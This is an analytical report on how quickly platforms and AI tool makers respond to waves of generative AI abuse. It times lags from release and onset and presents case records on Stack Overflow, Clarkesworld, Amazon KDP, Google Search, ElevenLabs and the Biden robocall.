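# How long platforms take to respond to waves of generative AI abuse

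## What counts as an abuse wave and how a response is timed

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. The online glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as the class of models that imitate the characteristics of their input data to generate synthetic content. These tools reached a mass public with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Most of their uses are ordinary work, but some people use them for fraud, harassment and spam. The companies that make the tools, and those that store or spread their output, then have to decide what to forbid and how to enforce it. The measured length of their response can change from weeks to months depending on which dates one uses.

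An abuse wave is a rapid rise in one kind of harmful or deceptive use that a generative AI tool has made cheap. The kind of abuse is usually not new. In *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), Marchal, Xu and colleagues analyzed 191 cases that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Most involved impersonation, forged evidence or invented personas and took little technical skill, and the researchers concluded that the tools had changed the costs of manipulation. In interviews for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026), professionals who police online abuse likewise described scale, speed and lower barriers to entry. The term "abuse wave" excludes attacks on AI systems themselves, such as prompts that strip a chatbot of its safeguards, although Marchal and her co-authors count these as misuse. It also excludes accidents, such as a chatbot inventing a fact unprompted.

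A rise in abuse is hard to show from incident counts. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count mixes how readily people report incidents, how many people use the systems, and how often that use does harm. A tenfold increase in newspaper stories about cloned voices could come from any of the three. The counts can also be unstable. The paper tests a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI harms, for conversations in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm. The search gave a harm count of 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The 2025 figure is based on only twelve entries, three of which are composites, including one built on a company's statement about its users. This uncertainty is acceptable in a chronology, which needs a date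 by which the abuse was plainly under way but does not need its exact size.

### Who can stop what

In the broad sense, a platform is any company that hosts, sells, ranks or carries content, or that supplies the tool that generates it. The European Union's Digital Services Act, in the text issued by the Council of the European Union, uses "online platform" more narrowly, for a service that stores what users give it and also spreads it to the public. The Act treats other companies differently according to what each one controls.

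A carrier, such as an internet access provider, only moves information. It is not liable for that information as long as it does not start the transmission, choose the receiver or change the content. It can cut a connection but cannot delete a post. A host stores the material and can remove it, demote it, stop it earning money or close the account behind it. It is exempt from liability while it has no actual knowledge of illegal content, or if it acts quickly after gaining that knowledge. Since the Act rules out any general duty to monitor, a host has little legal reason to look for illegal content before somebody complains, although it keeps its exemption if it does look. A search engine can lower a page in its results or remove it from them, but the page stays online.

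Tool makers fit this scheme poorly, because the definitions describe services that transmit or store what a user provides, and an image generator makes something new. How much control tool makers have depends on where the model runs. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can refuse requests, withdraw a feature or ban a customer. A company that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, gives up most of that control when it releases them. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes this happening with the image model Stable Diffusion, whose license and content filter did not substantially hinder the making of sexual deepfakes.

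A control point is a place where one actor can stop the abuse. A scam that uses a cloned voice may pass through the voice tool's server, a telephone network and a bank, and the company running each one sees only its own part of the scam. Any statement that "platforms" took six months to respond therefore needs to specify which company acted and at which control point.

### The steps of a response

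A complete response has five steps. The company first acknowledges the abuse in public, perhaps in a blog post. It then imposes a first restriction, often temporary and partial, such as pausing a feature or capping daily uploads. Next, it publishes a written rule that names the abuse and states what the company forbids or requires. The fourth step, working enforcement, begins when outside tests or figures show that the company applies the rule effectively. This date is usually the hardest to establish, because outsiders may not know for months whether the rule changed anything. The last step is a legal duty, dated from the day a law or regulation takes effect, which may be long after its adoption.

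Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found only 48 with any report that the editors had tagged as a response. Of the 163 tagged reports, 97% did not meet the database's definition of a response. They recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators, or a quote that a journalist had obtained from a spokesperson. The editors began tagging only in 2023 and rely on what people submit, so the figures probably understate how often companies respond. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, four fifths of them deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with responses. With no company to hold responsible, victims and their families turned to schools, the police and lawmakers. In such cases, a legal duty can exist before any platform has written a rule.

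A company can also reverse a step or apply it only in some countries. Ananny and Gillespie's *Public Platforms* describes a cycle, older than generative AI, in which a shock provokes an outcry and the company makes an exception to its usual practice. Some outcries end with only an apology. The paper's main example is Uber, whose algorithm raised fares in New York after Hurricane Sandy shut the subway in late October 2012. Uber halted the increase on November 1, but increases returned during another storm that December, reportedly to eight times the normal fare. A lasting cap on emergency prices came in July 2014 through an agreement with the state's attorney general, so the written rule and the legal commitment arrived together. Uber extended the cap across the United States but not abroad, and fares in Sydney jumped during a hostage-taking that December. Timing only the first restriction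 would put Uber's response at a few days and miss the later increases.

### Two starting points

A lag is the time from a starting date to a named step, and both must be stated. The starting date can be the release date, when the tool or feature behind the wave became publicly available, or the onset, the date of the first documented abuse at scale. Suppose a company releases an image tool on March 1, and on September 6 a newspaper documents hundreds of fake nude pictures made with it. The rest of this invented timeline follows.

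| Event | Date | Time from release | Time from onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | March 1 | – | – |
| Onset | September 6 | 27 weeks | – |
| Acknowledgement | September 9 | 27 weeks | 3 days |
| First restriction | September 20 | 29 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Written rule | November 1 | 35 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Working enforcement | February 21, next year | 51 weeks | 24 weeks |
| Legal duty | September 5, next year | 79 weeks | 52 weeks |

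The first restriction came almost seven months after the tool's release and two weeks after the onset of the abuse wave. The time from release covers the whole period in which the tool could be abused, including months when perhaps nobody did. The time from onset is fairer for judging the company because it comes closer to how fast the company acted once the evidence was public. The time from release is more practical for forecasting what will happen after a new launch, since the release date is the only one known on launch day.

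Release dates are easy to confirm but may mark the wrong moment. *Video Deepfake Abuse* notes that after Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, early misuse fell mostly on celebrities, and tools that hobbyists built in later months widened access. The onset of abuse is a more relevant starting point but is harder to date. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) list "temporal ambiguities" among their main difficulties as editors: some harms have no clear first day, some are still going on, and journalists fold separate events into one story. They add that one system can harm many people in nearly the same way, so an editor has to decide whether to count one incident or a thousand. An onset date is therefore the date on which somebody wrote the abuse down. If a researcher later finds that victims of the invented image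 tool had been posting on a forum in large numbers since May 10, the lag to the first restriction grows from two weeks to nineteen, even though the company's actions are the same.

Rules in neighboring fields are hard to date for the same reason. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) compares AI vendors' policies on reporting security flaws with the record of AI incidents. The first such policy to mention AI was Tripadvisor's, in late 2018, while public reports of AI incidents go back to 2012. The gap is about six years, but only if such a policy should have covered the kind of incident reported in 2012.

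### Recognition, action and effect

Economists faced this problem long ago in fighting recessions. Milton Friedman's *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948) divided the delay of any corrective action into three parts: from the need for action to the recognition of that need, from recognition to action, and from action to effect. Later economists call the first two together the inside lag and the third the outside lag.

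If the response to abuse of the invented image tool is timed from the newspaper story, recognition took three days, action took eleven days and effect took 22 weeks. Faster decisions at headquarters would have shortened the response very little. If it is timed from the forum posts, recognition alone took more than 17 weeks, which suggests that the company was not looking for abuse. A single total would not show either the slow effect or the late recognition.

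Friedman wanted taxes and welfare payments to adjust automatically to the economy, because an automatic reaction has no recognition lag. An upload cap already in place on launch day avoids the lag in the same way, as does a filter that blocks requests to undress photographs of real people. In principle, a company could act even before the need arises if it could forecast the abuse, but Friedman had a low opinion of forecasters and preferred prompt assessment of the present.

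Friedman's other observation applies less neatly to platforms. He suggested that the measures a government can take fastest tend to be the slowest to work. A central bank can buy bonds at once, for example, but the effect on spending comes late. Written rules seem to follow this pattern, since publishing one is quick and changing what people upload is slow. Switching off a feature on the company's own server does not, because it is quick to do and takes effect quickly. Friedman himself called much of this analysis "highly conjectural." He also worried that a long and variable delay could bring a remedy into force after the economy had already turned. That danger is probably worse for platforms because abusers, unlike recessions, can deliberately evade a response, for instance by moving to another tool while the company is still drafting a rule about the first one.

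### Open cases and missing cases

An open case is one where a step has not yet happened, so only a minimum lag is known. Medical statisticians call this censoring. In *Survival Analysis Part I*, Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) give the standard example of a patient who has not relapsed when a study closes, so the recorded time is shorter than the true time by an unknown amount. Suppose three of five waves led to a written rule, after 4, 8 and 12 weeks, and the other two have gone 30 and 40 weeks without one. Dropping the open cases gives an average of 8 weeks. With them included, the median is 12 weeks, and the average can't be calculated because nobody knows when or whether the last two will end.

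The usual remedy, the Kaplan–Meier method, keeps each case in the calculation until the event happens or observation ends. According to Clark and colleagues, the method requires that cases that drop out of view be as likely to reach the event later as those that stay. Companies may well not meet this condition, since one that stops answering questions about a rule is perhaps less likely to write one.

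Open cases are at least visible in the list, but waves without a response are missing entirely if a researcher collects waves by searching for announcements of new rules. Epidemiologists call this problem right truncation. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an early estimate of the time from COVID-19 infection to symptoms of 3.49 days without a correction for truncation and 4.69 days with it. In a fast-growing epidemic with long delays, the error can cut the estimated average delay by up to half. New kinds of AI abuse also grow fast, and the most recent ones have had the least time to produce a slow response.

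Marchal and her co-authors warn that their media reports under-represent covert operations and misuse that companies keep private, and the incident databases lean toward dramatic events reported in English. Abuse that nobody noticed got no response, so leaving it out makes platforms look faster than they are. Abuse that a tool maker blocked in testing or in its first week also never makes the news, and leaving that out makes platforms look slower. Nobody has measured which omission is larger. A forecaster who takes frequencies from past cases (the reference class) is therefore using waves that grew big enough to notice and, in most instances, lasted long enough to report.

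### What each kind of evidence can show

Case chronologies date the events in a single wave. They can show that a company restricted a feature before it wrote a rule, or that it quietly dropped the restriction. A statement issued the day after a newspaper story does not prove that the story prompted it, and a handful of well-documented cases cannot show what usually happens.

Surveys of platform rules can show how common a written rule is and what it covers. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), for example, collects and annotates the web pages on which 40 of the most popular social media platforms respond to AI-generated content. Unless researchers recover older versions of the pages, a survey like this shows only that a rule existed by the day it was done. It cannot show whether platforms enforce the rule.

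Researchers test that directly with audits, in which they upload or report forbidden items and record what the company removes and how quickly. Takedown time is the time from the report of a single item to its removal. It differs from lag, since a company might delete reported pictures within a day and still have taken two years to start doing so. An audit's result holds only for the kind of item tested and the weeks of the test.

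Mathematical models estimate how much harm a delay causes, given assumptions about how fast abusive material spreads and how much of it people report. They can suggest whether removal within two hours would prevent much more harm than removal within 48 hours. Because the delay is an input that the modeler sets, these models cannot show how long a company will take to respond.

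## Case records: AI-written books, submissions and search spam

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on November 30, 2022. By the following spring, people were using it to answer questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow, submit stories to the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld, write e-books for Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), and fill websites aimed at Google's search results. The four cases share a release date, so their lags from release can be compared.

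The lags from onset are less comparable because different people noticed each wave. For Stack Overflow and Clarkesworld, the onset below is the day the site's own moderators or editor described the flood. For Amazon, it is February 21, 2023, when Reuters reported more than 200 Kindle e-books that named ChatGPT as author or co-author. For Google, it is May 1, 2023, when NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, listed 49 sites that appeared to consist almost entirely of AI-written articles.

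| Step | Date | From release | From onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow bans ChatGPT answers | December 5, 2022 | 5 days | same day |
| Its owner halts most enforcement | May 29, 2023 | 26 weeks | 25 weeks |
| Stack Overflow shows the rule to everyone who answers | January 2024 | 58 weeks | 57 weeks |
| Clarkesworld closes submissions | February 20, 2023 | 12 weeks | 5 days |
| Clarkesworld reopens with a filter | March 2023 | 13–17 weeks | 2–6 weeks |
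| Amazon requires disclosure of AI content | September 6, 2023 | 40 weeks | 28 weeks |
| Amazon announces a lower cap on new titles | September 18, 2023 | 42 weeks | 30 weeks |
| Google publishes guidance on AI content | February 8, 2023 | 10 weeks | 12 weeks before |
| Google bans "scaled content abuse" | March 5, 2024 | 66 weeks | 44 weeks |

### Stack Overflow

On Stack Overflow, users answer each other's programming questions, and volunteer moderators delete bad posts and suspend offenders. Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quotes the moderators' notice of the temporary ban. They complained that the chatbot's answers were often wrong but "typically look like they might be good," and that people without the expertise to check them could produce them easily. Unlike a beginner's wrong answer, which is usually easy to recognize, a fluent one takes an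 expert volunteer some time to refute. The moderators therefore banned all use of the tool, even for answers that would otherwise have been acceptable.

One post served as the acknowledgement, the first restriction and the written rule. The recorded lag from onset is zero partly because nobody outside the site had documented the flood before the moderators did. AI-written posts, and complaints about them, had also appeared elsewhere on the company's network at least a month before ChatGPT's release.

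That network is Stack Exchange, nearly 180 question-and-answer communities on subjects from cooking to mathematics. The company that runs it, also called Stack Overflow, decided against a general ban and left the choice to each community, DevClass reported. Eighteen had a ban by April 2023. Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, used these differing decisions as a natural experiment. They ran a detection program on 230,000 answers from the first 18 weeks after ChatGPT's release and counted an answer as AI-written if the program rated that more than 90% likely. By that measure, 3.6% of the answers were AI-written. Before the bans, the share was about the same in communities that later banned AI text and in those that did not. Afterwards, it fell sharply where moderators enforced a ban and rose slowly elsewhere.

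This is probably the best evidence that any of the text rules in this section reduced AI content, but it does not cover Stack Overflow. The busiest community in the matched sample had about 525 questions in its busiest week, while Stack Overflow had 109,120 in November 2022, according to Cornelißen's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026).

The bans also had side effects. Communities that adopted one received 13% more questions than comparable communities without one, but the share of questions with an accepted answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, from roughly 17%. Both changes came from communities on subjects such as culture and the arts. Neither measure changed significantly in scientific and technical communities, which resemble Stack Overflow more closely.

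Enforcement on Stack Overflow broke down over what counted as evidence of AI use. On May 29, 2023, the company privately ordered moderators to stop suspending people for AI content in general. Stack Exchange (2023) published the full order that July. Staff had run commercial detectors on posts written before ChatGPT existed, so nearly every alarm had to be false, and the detectors misjudged 32% of those posts, give or take six points. Using two detectors and acting if either raised an alarm increased the error rate to around 50%. Acting only if several agreed reduced it to about 12%, still too high to justify suspensions. From then on, moderators could accept as proof only a user's voluntary admission or an obvious leftover from pasting, such as a mention of the chatbot's knowledge cutoff.

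The order went further than the test justified. A detector's false alarms depend on how strict its threshold is. At the threshold Ma and colleagues used, the detector flagged only 3.6% of all answers, human and machine, so it can't have misjudged a third of the human ones. The company's charge of bias was also weaker than it looked. Moderators had suspended users in Pakistan at 3.6 times the rate that their participation would predict, and users in the United States at 0.6 times, but a commenter under the published order pointed out that the same figures would appear if people in some countries simply used ChatGPT more. Moderators who spoke to IT Brew for *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023) also disputed the premise, insisting that detectors had never played a large part in their decisions.

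Stack Exchange moderators went on strike on June 5, 2023. By June 9 their open letter had more than 1,100 signatures, including those of over 100 of the network's 538 moderators. The company said the strikers were a small number, 22% of moderators, but they included most of the people who did the work. On Stack Overflow, 15 of 24 active moderators had stopped, by one striker's count. During the strike, spam on the network often stayed up for half an hour or more. After about two months the company replaced its order restricting action against AI answers, and the two sides reached an agreement on August 2. Stack Overflow's written rules banned AI answers throughout, so a survey of those rules in June 2023 would have missed that moderators could almost never enforce the ban.

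Enforcement since then has depended more on telling people about the rule. In January 2024 the company began showing a reminder to everyone who starts to write an answer. Stack Exchange reported that during a trial of the reminder, users flagged fewer posts as AI-generated and the rate of answering did not change significantly. Fewer flags could mean fewer AI answers or better-disguised ones. *SOGPTSpotter* (2026) describes a detection program for this kind of site. The researchers scanned Stack Overflow, found 146 suspicious answers and reported 50 of them. Trusted contributors agreed in 47 cases and deleted the posts. The test shows that some rule-breaking answers remained on the site, but not how common they were. No outside measurement shows when enforcement began to work on Stack Overflow.

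Researchers disagree about how the ban affected Stack Overflow. Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and Kannan, in *Unraveling the Impact*, compared the site with AskProgramming, a forum on Reddit. After the ban, Stack Overflow's answers became longer and received more votes, but people posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer newcomers took part. The ban came only five days after ChatGPT's release, so it is hard to tell users whom the ban put off from those who began asking ChatGPT instead. The comparison with Reddit solves this problem only if ChatGPT drew users from both sites equally. The researchers also checked their results against Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT, which provides a cleaner test but was a different event from Stack Overflow's ban.

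The later decline in Stack Overflow's new questions was far larger than any estimate of the ban's effect. Cornelißen gives 17,915 new questions for December 2024 and 969 for September 2026, down from 109,120 in the month of ChatGPT's release. The ban kept AI text off the site but did not stop users from leaving for AI. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* describes the company's later experiment with machine-drafted answers on a few smaller communities, with human approval before publication. Stack Overflow's ban was still in place at the time.

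### Clarkesworld

Clarkesworld pays 12 cents a word for stories of 1,000 to 22,000 words, or $120 to $2,640 a story, and accepts submissions from anyone at any time. The pay and open submissions attracted people who had watched videos about making money with ChatGPT. Neil Clarke, the magazine's founder and editor, had to ban a growing number of people for plagiarized or machine-written work. Fast Company Middle East gives his figures as under 25 a month before October 2022, 50 in December and just under 120 in January.

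Clarke (2023), in *A Concerning Trend*, made Clarkesworld's problem with machine-written submissions public on February 15, 2023. By then, 38% of the month's submissions had led to bans, according to the extract in Willison (2023). Other editors had told Clarke that magazines which were always open and paid well were the worst affected. Five days later, Clarke closed the submission form. The month's total was then about 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones, according to Black Gate's *Flood of AI-Written Fiction Shuts Down Clarkesworld Submissions*. He told Kotaku that he had decided "in the spur of the moment" because the alternative was to "play whack-a-mole all day."

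The five-day lag is counted from Clarke's own post. If the wave began in December, when bans doubled, the lag is closer to eleven weeks. For most of that time, the old method of having readers work through the pile and the editor ban obvious cheats still worked. Ten fakes a month among more than a thousand stories were a nuisance, but with five hundred among 1,200, the volunteers were spending their time reading machine text.

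The closure kept out every AI-written story, but it also shut out every honest writer who had a story ready. Clarke reopened submissions in March 2023 with a different process. In 2025 the magazine received 14,805 submissions, not counting those that ended in a ban (Clarke, 2026, *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*). The monthly average was about 130 higher than in 2024. The number of stories that he suspected of AI help but could not prove also rose by roughly 130 a month, which suggests that honest submissions hardly grew.

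Clarke's new process starts with an automated check that he wrote, whose criteria he keeps secret and changes regularly. Stories that fail go into a separate queue that only he reads. He bans an author only when he is certain that a story is AI-written. If he is 99% sure, he rejects the story and marks the author for closer scrutiny. Stories that the check wrongly diverted go back to the main queue, and the magazine has published some of them. Innocent authors usually face, at worst, a delay of hours to a couple of weeks. Clarke calls the check a "pressure valve" because its purpose is to keep the main queue readable rather than to save him time. By his account, it has withstood surges considerably worse than the one that closed the magazine to submissions.

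This comes close to working enforcement within six weeks of onset, though the evidence is Clarke's own. The queue of suspicious submissions has added substantially to his work and delayed his plans to accept stories in other languages. The first waves were wholly machine-written and came from outside the United States, but much of the current material is partly machine-written, and the United States is now the main source. Clarke had already rejected commercial detectors as unreliable when he closed the submission form, and soon afterwards he told the radio program Marketplace that "We're never going to beat this" and that editors would end up like people who run spam filters.

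### Why the small gatekeepers were fast

Both fast responders had moderators or editors who read submissions themselves, so they could recognize the abuse as soon as they noticed a pattern. At a company the size of Amazon, the people who read complaints do not write the rules, and most uploads pass through software before any employee looks at them.

Small operators could also use cruder measures. When Clarke shut the form, he lost no revenue that week, had no contracts with uploaders and needed nobody's permission. He had written the submission software himself. A magazine also has no duty to accept anything, so a wrong rejection disappoints the writer but doesn't start a dispute. Stack Overflow received more than 100,000 questions a month, but its moderators could act like a small operator as long as the company left them alone. When the company intervened, it weighed the risks of wrongful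 suspensions and a reputation for bias, and enforcement became slower and weaker.

Size alone therefore explains less than it first appears to. Having a single control point matters more, and so does being free to block some legitimate submissions for a while. Every story for Clarkesworld must pass through one form. KDP also has a single upload form, but it lacked that freedom, because closing the form would have stopped thousands of legitimate authors from earning a living and Amazon from taking its share.

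### Kindle Direct Publishing

Anyone can upload a book to KDP and have it on sale in Amazon's store within days. After the Reuters report of February 2023, the problem shifted from books that openly named ChatGPT to books that hid its use. That summer reporters found machine-written travel guides with invented authors. On August 7 the publishing commentator Jane Friedman reported that a handful of books she had not written were on sale under her name. She believed a chatbot had written them. Amazon's staff first asked whether she had trademarked her name, which she had not. Amazon removed the titles after her complaint spread.

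Amazon took the book down quickly, but only after the case drew publicity. The company had a complaint process for trademark owners but none suited to an author whose name a stranger had put on an AI-generated book. The book already violated the spirit of Amazon's rules, which forbid descriptions that mislead customers, but the complaint failed when a staff member had to fit it into a category.

The written rule followed a month later, on September 6, in an announcement on KDP's community forum that The Bookseller quotes. It took effect the same day and required publishers to tell Amazon about AI-generated text, images or translations whenever they published a new book or republished an edited one. Publishers Weekly explained that text written by a tool counts as AI-generated even if the publisher then edits it heavily. If an author writes the text and uses the tool to polish it or collect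 ideas, the book counts as AI-assisted and the author doesn't have to report it.

The rule only requires sellers to disclose AI-generated content to Amazon, not to readers. A week later, AWSInsider (2023) noted that the company had not explained what it would do with the disclosures. The rule could do little about fraud like the Jane Friedman case just before it, because a seller who would put her name on a fake book was very unlikely to disclose using AI.

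To limit volume, KDP announced on September 18 that it was lowering its existing cap on new titles. It confirmed to the Authors Guild (2023), the American writers' association, that the new cap was three a day and might change. In most of the timelines so far, a restriction came first and a full rule later, but Amazon's written rule came twelve days before its restriction. Both came more than six months after the first count of ChatGPT books.

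By Amazon's account, the cap was a precaution, not the usual platform reaction to a flood. "We have not seen a spike in our publishing numbers," the company wrote, adding that the cap would affect very few publishers. Outsiders cannot check this because Amazon does not publish daily counts of new titles. The statement may well be true, but a stable total does not rule out harm. A few thousand fake books can crowd out real ones in a narrow category, or under one author's name, without noticeably changing the total for a store that size.

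Amazon's limit of three titles a day is loose, since it allows one account more than a thousand titles a year, far more than any human author and most small presses publish. Someone who uses several accounts, or uploads two books every day, would never reach it. The limit stops only the crudest mass uploading, and Amazon can still grant exceptions. Nobody outside the company knows how many publishers have reached it.

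Information about abuse since then comes from outsiders using detection software. In late 2025 the detection company Originality.ai tested 558 books published in Amazon's herbal remedies category between January and September of that year and judged 82% of them likely to be AI-written. The company sells the software it used, and herbal medicine is probably among the worst-affected categories. But even if the software had a large error rate, many AI-written health guides would still have been on sale two years after the rule. Most of them may comply with it, if their publishers declared the AI use to Amazon.

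In late November 2026, Amazon's *Content Guidelines* still contained the September 2023 disclosure rule, with the same two definitions. Publishers are responsible for checking that AI content respects copyright and the other guidelines, and Amazon may reject books that typically disappoint customers. The AI section does not commit Amazon to showing disclosures to buyers. The same help pages now offer publishers trial versions of Amazon's own machine translation and synthetic-voice audiobooks, so the company is unlikely to treat AI content as an abuse in itself. Amazon has published no figures on disclosures, resulting rejections or publishers who failed to disclose. Measured from the rule to working enforcement, KDP's lag is more than three years so far, and the case remains open.

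### Google Search

Google is the one company here that had a relevant rule before the wave. It had long treated automatically generated text as spam if people published it to manipulate rankings, and in April 2022 its search advocate John Mueller put AI-written text in that category. Because the rule already existed, it had no recognition lag. Google then loosened it. In guidance of February 8, 2023, it said that it rewards good content however people produce it, and that using AI is a violation only when the main purpose is to manipulate rankings. The guidance named AI and came ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, but in practice it gave publishers permission to use AI.

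Spammers were not the only ones publishing machine-written text. The technology site CNET had already used software to write explainers for several months, and suspended the practice after an investigation found errors (Fortune, 2023). In May, NewsGuard listed 49 anonymous content farms. In June, it reported that advertisements from 141 well-known brands were running on such sites, and that Google's advertising service had placed more than 90% of them. Google could therefore either lower the sites in its search results or stop paying them.

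Google's policy against "scaled content abuse" took effect on March 5, 2024. It covers the production of many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than to help users, whether people, software or both do the writing. It replaced a rule based on automation with one based on purpose and quantity, so Google's staff do not have to prove that a machine wrote a page, the problem that had stalled enforcement at Stack Overflow. Stack Exchange had taken the same approach in its order of May 2023, when it told moderators that they could still suspend people for repeated low-quality posts as long as they did not cite AI as a reason.

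Google began enforcing the policy at once, and within days site owners reported receiving notices of manual penalties. Ian Nuttall, who builds content websites, found that 837 of the 49,345 sites he monitored (1.7%) had vanished from Google's index, though he had not chosen those sites to represent the web. In late April Google reported that the policy and changes to its ranking system had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in results by 45%, compared with the 40% it had predicted. It did not publish the method behind either figure. Google ran further rounds of spam filtering in June and December 2024 and in August 2025.

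The first weeks after the March 2024 policy may not show its lasting effect. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff and colleagues (2024) followed 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year that ended before the policy. Google's updates did push spam sites down, but mostly for a short time, after which the sites adapted and returned. The study covers all kinds of review spam, most of it probably not AI-written.

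Later measurements count all AI text, not only spam. Originality.ai has sampled the top 20 results for a fixed set of searches since 2019, and estimates that the AI-written share was about 2% that year and between 17% and 20% for most of 2025. The series shows no sign that the policy held back AI text as such, which Google never promised to do. The search-marketing firm Graphite reported in October 2025 that roughly half of newly published web articles were AI-written, against about 14% of the articles that ranked in Google. The gap is consistent with Google's system demoting mass-produced text, but also with Google favoring older sites with established reputations, as it did long before ChatGPT. Both firms rely on detectors, and a detector that wrongly flags 4% of human articles would account for a sizable part of a 14% share.

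NewsGuard's count had grown from 49 sites to more than 1,200 by May 2025. It includes sites whether or not anyone finds them through search, so it can rise even while Google's policy works. Still, the growth shows that removal from Google's results has not made it unprofitable to start such sites, which can also draw readers from social media.

Google now also publishes AI text on its own results page. In May 2025 Clarke complained that, for over a month, searches for Clarkesworld had shown an AI summary with the false claim that the magazine published AI-generated stories. Many people, including Google employees, had reported the error, but the summary was still there. The rules on scaled content did not apply because Google had generated the summary itself.

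## Case records: cloned voices and faces in fraud

Fraud with a cloned voice starts with a recording of someone talking and usually involves several companies, while an AI-written book or spam page has to get past only one.

Voice cloning generates new speech in a particular person's voice. Developers first train a model on recordings of many speakers, so that it learns to turn text into speech and reproduce the differences between voices. A customer then uploads a sample of one person talking. The software converts the sample into a list of numbers that captures features such as pitch, timbre and accent, and the model uses those numbers to speak whatever the customer types in that person's voice. A short sample is enough because the model has already learned pronunciation and rhythm from the other speakers and needs only the new speaker's traits. In January 2023 the startup ElevenLabs asked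 for a clean recording of over a minute, according to Vice's Joseph Cox. A published interview or a few online videos can provide that much audio.

Four kinds of company can be involved in fraud that uses a cloned voice or face. The tool maker has the voice sample and the typed script, but can't tell whether the customer will use the result for an audiobook or a scam call. The phone carrier knows which number placed the call and how many other calls it placed, but does not listen to them. The bank receives an order from a genuine customer who wants to send the money. If the fraudster advertises instead of calling, the ad platform has the picture, the text and the advertiser's payment, but may not learn what happened after the click. Few schemes involve all four companies, and in most of them the victim is the only person who could connect the parts.

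### ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs released a trial version of its software in January 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that the company had built it for dubbing films, audiobooks and games. On January 29, users of the anonymous forum 4chan posted clips of imitated celebrity voices reading racist and violent texts, including one that sounded like the actor Emma Watson reading from *Mein Kampf*. One of the posts linked to the ElevenLabs trial. The next day the company acknowledged "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases" and said it was considering requiring payment details or proof of identity, or manually checking every cloning request.

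An update of Wednesday, February 1, to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023) lists the measures the company had chosen: free users would no longer be able to create custom voices, the company would ban accounts reported for harmful content, and it would launch a tool to detect AI-generated audio. The company acknowledged the abuse one day after it began and announced a first restriction two days later. That announcement came at most a few weeks after the tool's release. According to The Verge, general access seemed to have opened only that weekend, in which case the release and the start of the abuse almost coincide.

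ElevenLabs ran the model on its own servers, so it controlled access as fully as Clarkesworld's editor controlled his submission form. Blocking free users cost the company no revenue and gave some of them a reason to subscribe, whereas checking each request by hand would have taken more staff time with every new customer. Payment details help the company trace an abuser afterwards, but they do not show whether the voice belongs to the person paying.

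The Verge's reporters had also used the tool to make a fake President Joe Biden announce an invasion of Russia, almost a year before somebody targeted voters with a fake Biden.

In March 2025, investigators at the American consumer organization Consumer Reports tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio. Their report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, covers products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. According to IT Brew (2025), ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo let them proceed once they had ticked a box or made a similar declaration that they had the legal right to the voice. Descript made them read and record a statement of consent, which Consumer Reports considered easy to get around. Resemble AI's safeguards were somewhat better than a checkbox but also had gaps.

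All six products are probably only as protective as the weakest one, because a clone made on a service that requires only a checkbox could read another service's consent statement aloud. The test covered the barrier to creating a clone, not how many fraudsters the companies catch later by monitoring scripts or tracing audio. But ElevenLabs still had no effective consent check 25 months after its first restriction.

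### The Biden robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in which a voice like Biden's urged them to stay home. Fortune (2024) reported that their phones showed the personal cell number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. Steve Kramer, a political consultant working for Biden's challenger Dean Phillips, later admitted arranging the calls and said he meant them as a warning about the technology. Phillips denied knowing about the scheme. New Hampshire Public Radio (NHPR, 2024) reported that Kramer had allegedly hired a street magician from Louisiana to make the audio.

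| Step | Date | Time from the calls |
|---|---|---|
| Calls go out | January 21, 2024 | – |
| ElevenLabs suspends the account behind the audio | by January 27 | within 6 days |
| Regulator's chair proposes a ruling on AI voices | January 31 | 10 days |
| Commission adopts the ruling | February 2 | 12 days |
| Ruling published and in force | February 8 | 18 days |
| Regulator proposes fines | May 2024 | 4 months |
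| Phone carrier settles for $1 million | August 21 | 30 weeks |
| Regulator fines Kramer $6 million | September 26 | 36 weeks |
| Jury acquits Kramer of the state charges | June 2025 | 17 months |

The tool maker, ElevenLabs, acted first, but only after Pindrop, which sells voice-fraud detection, analyzed the recording and attributed it to ElevenLabs' software. ElevenLabs then traced the audio to a customer and suspended the account, an unnamed person familiar with the matter told Fortune. By then voters had heard the message and the primary was probably over.

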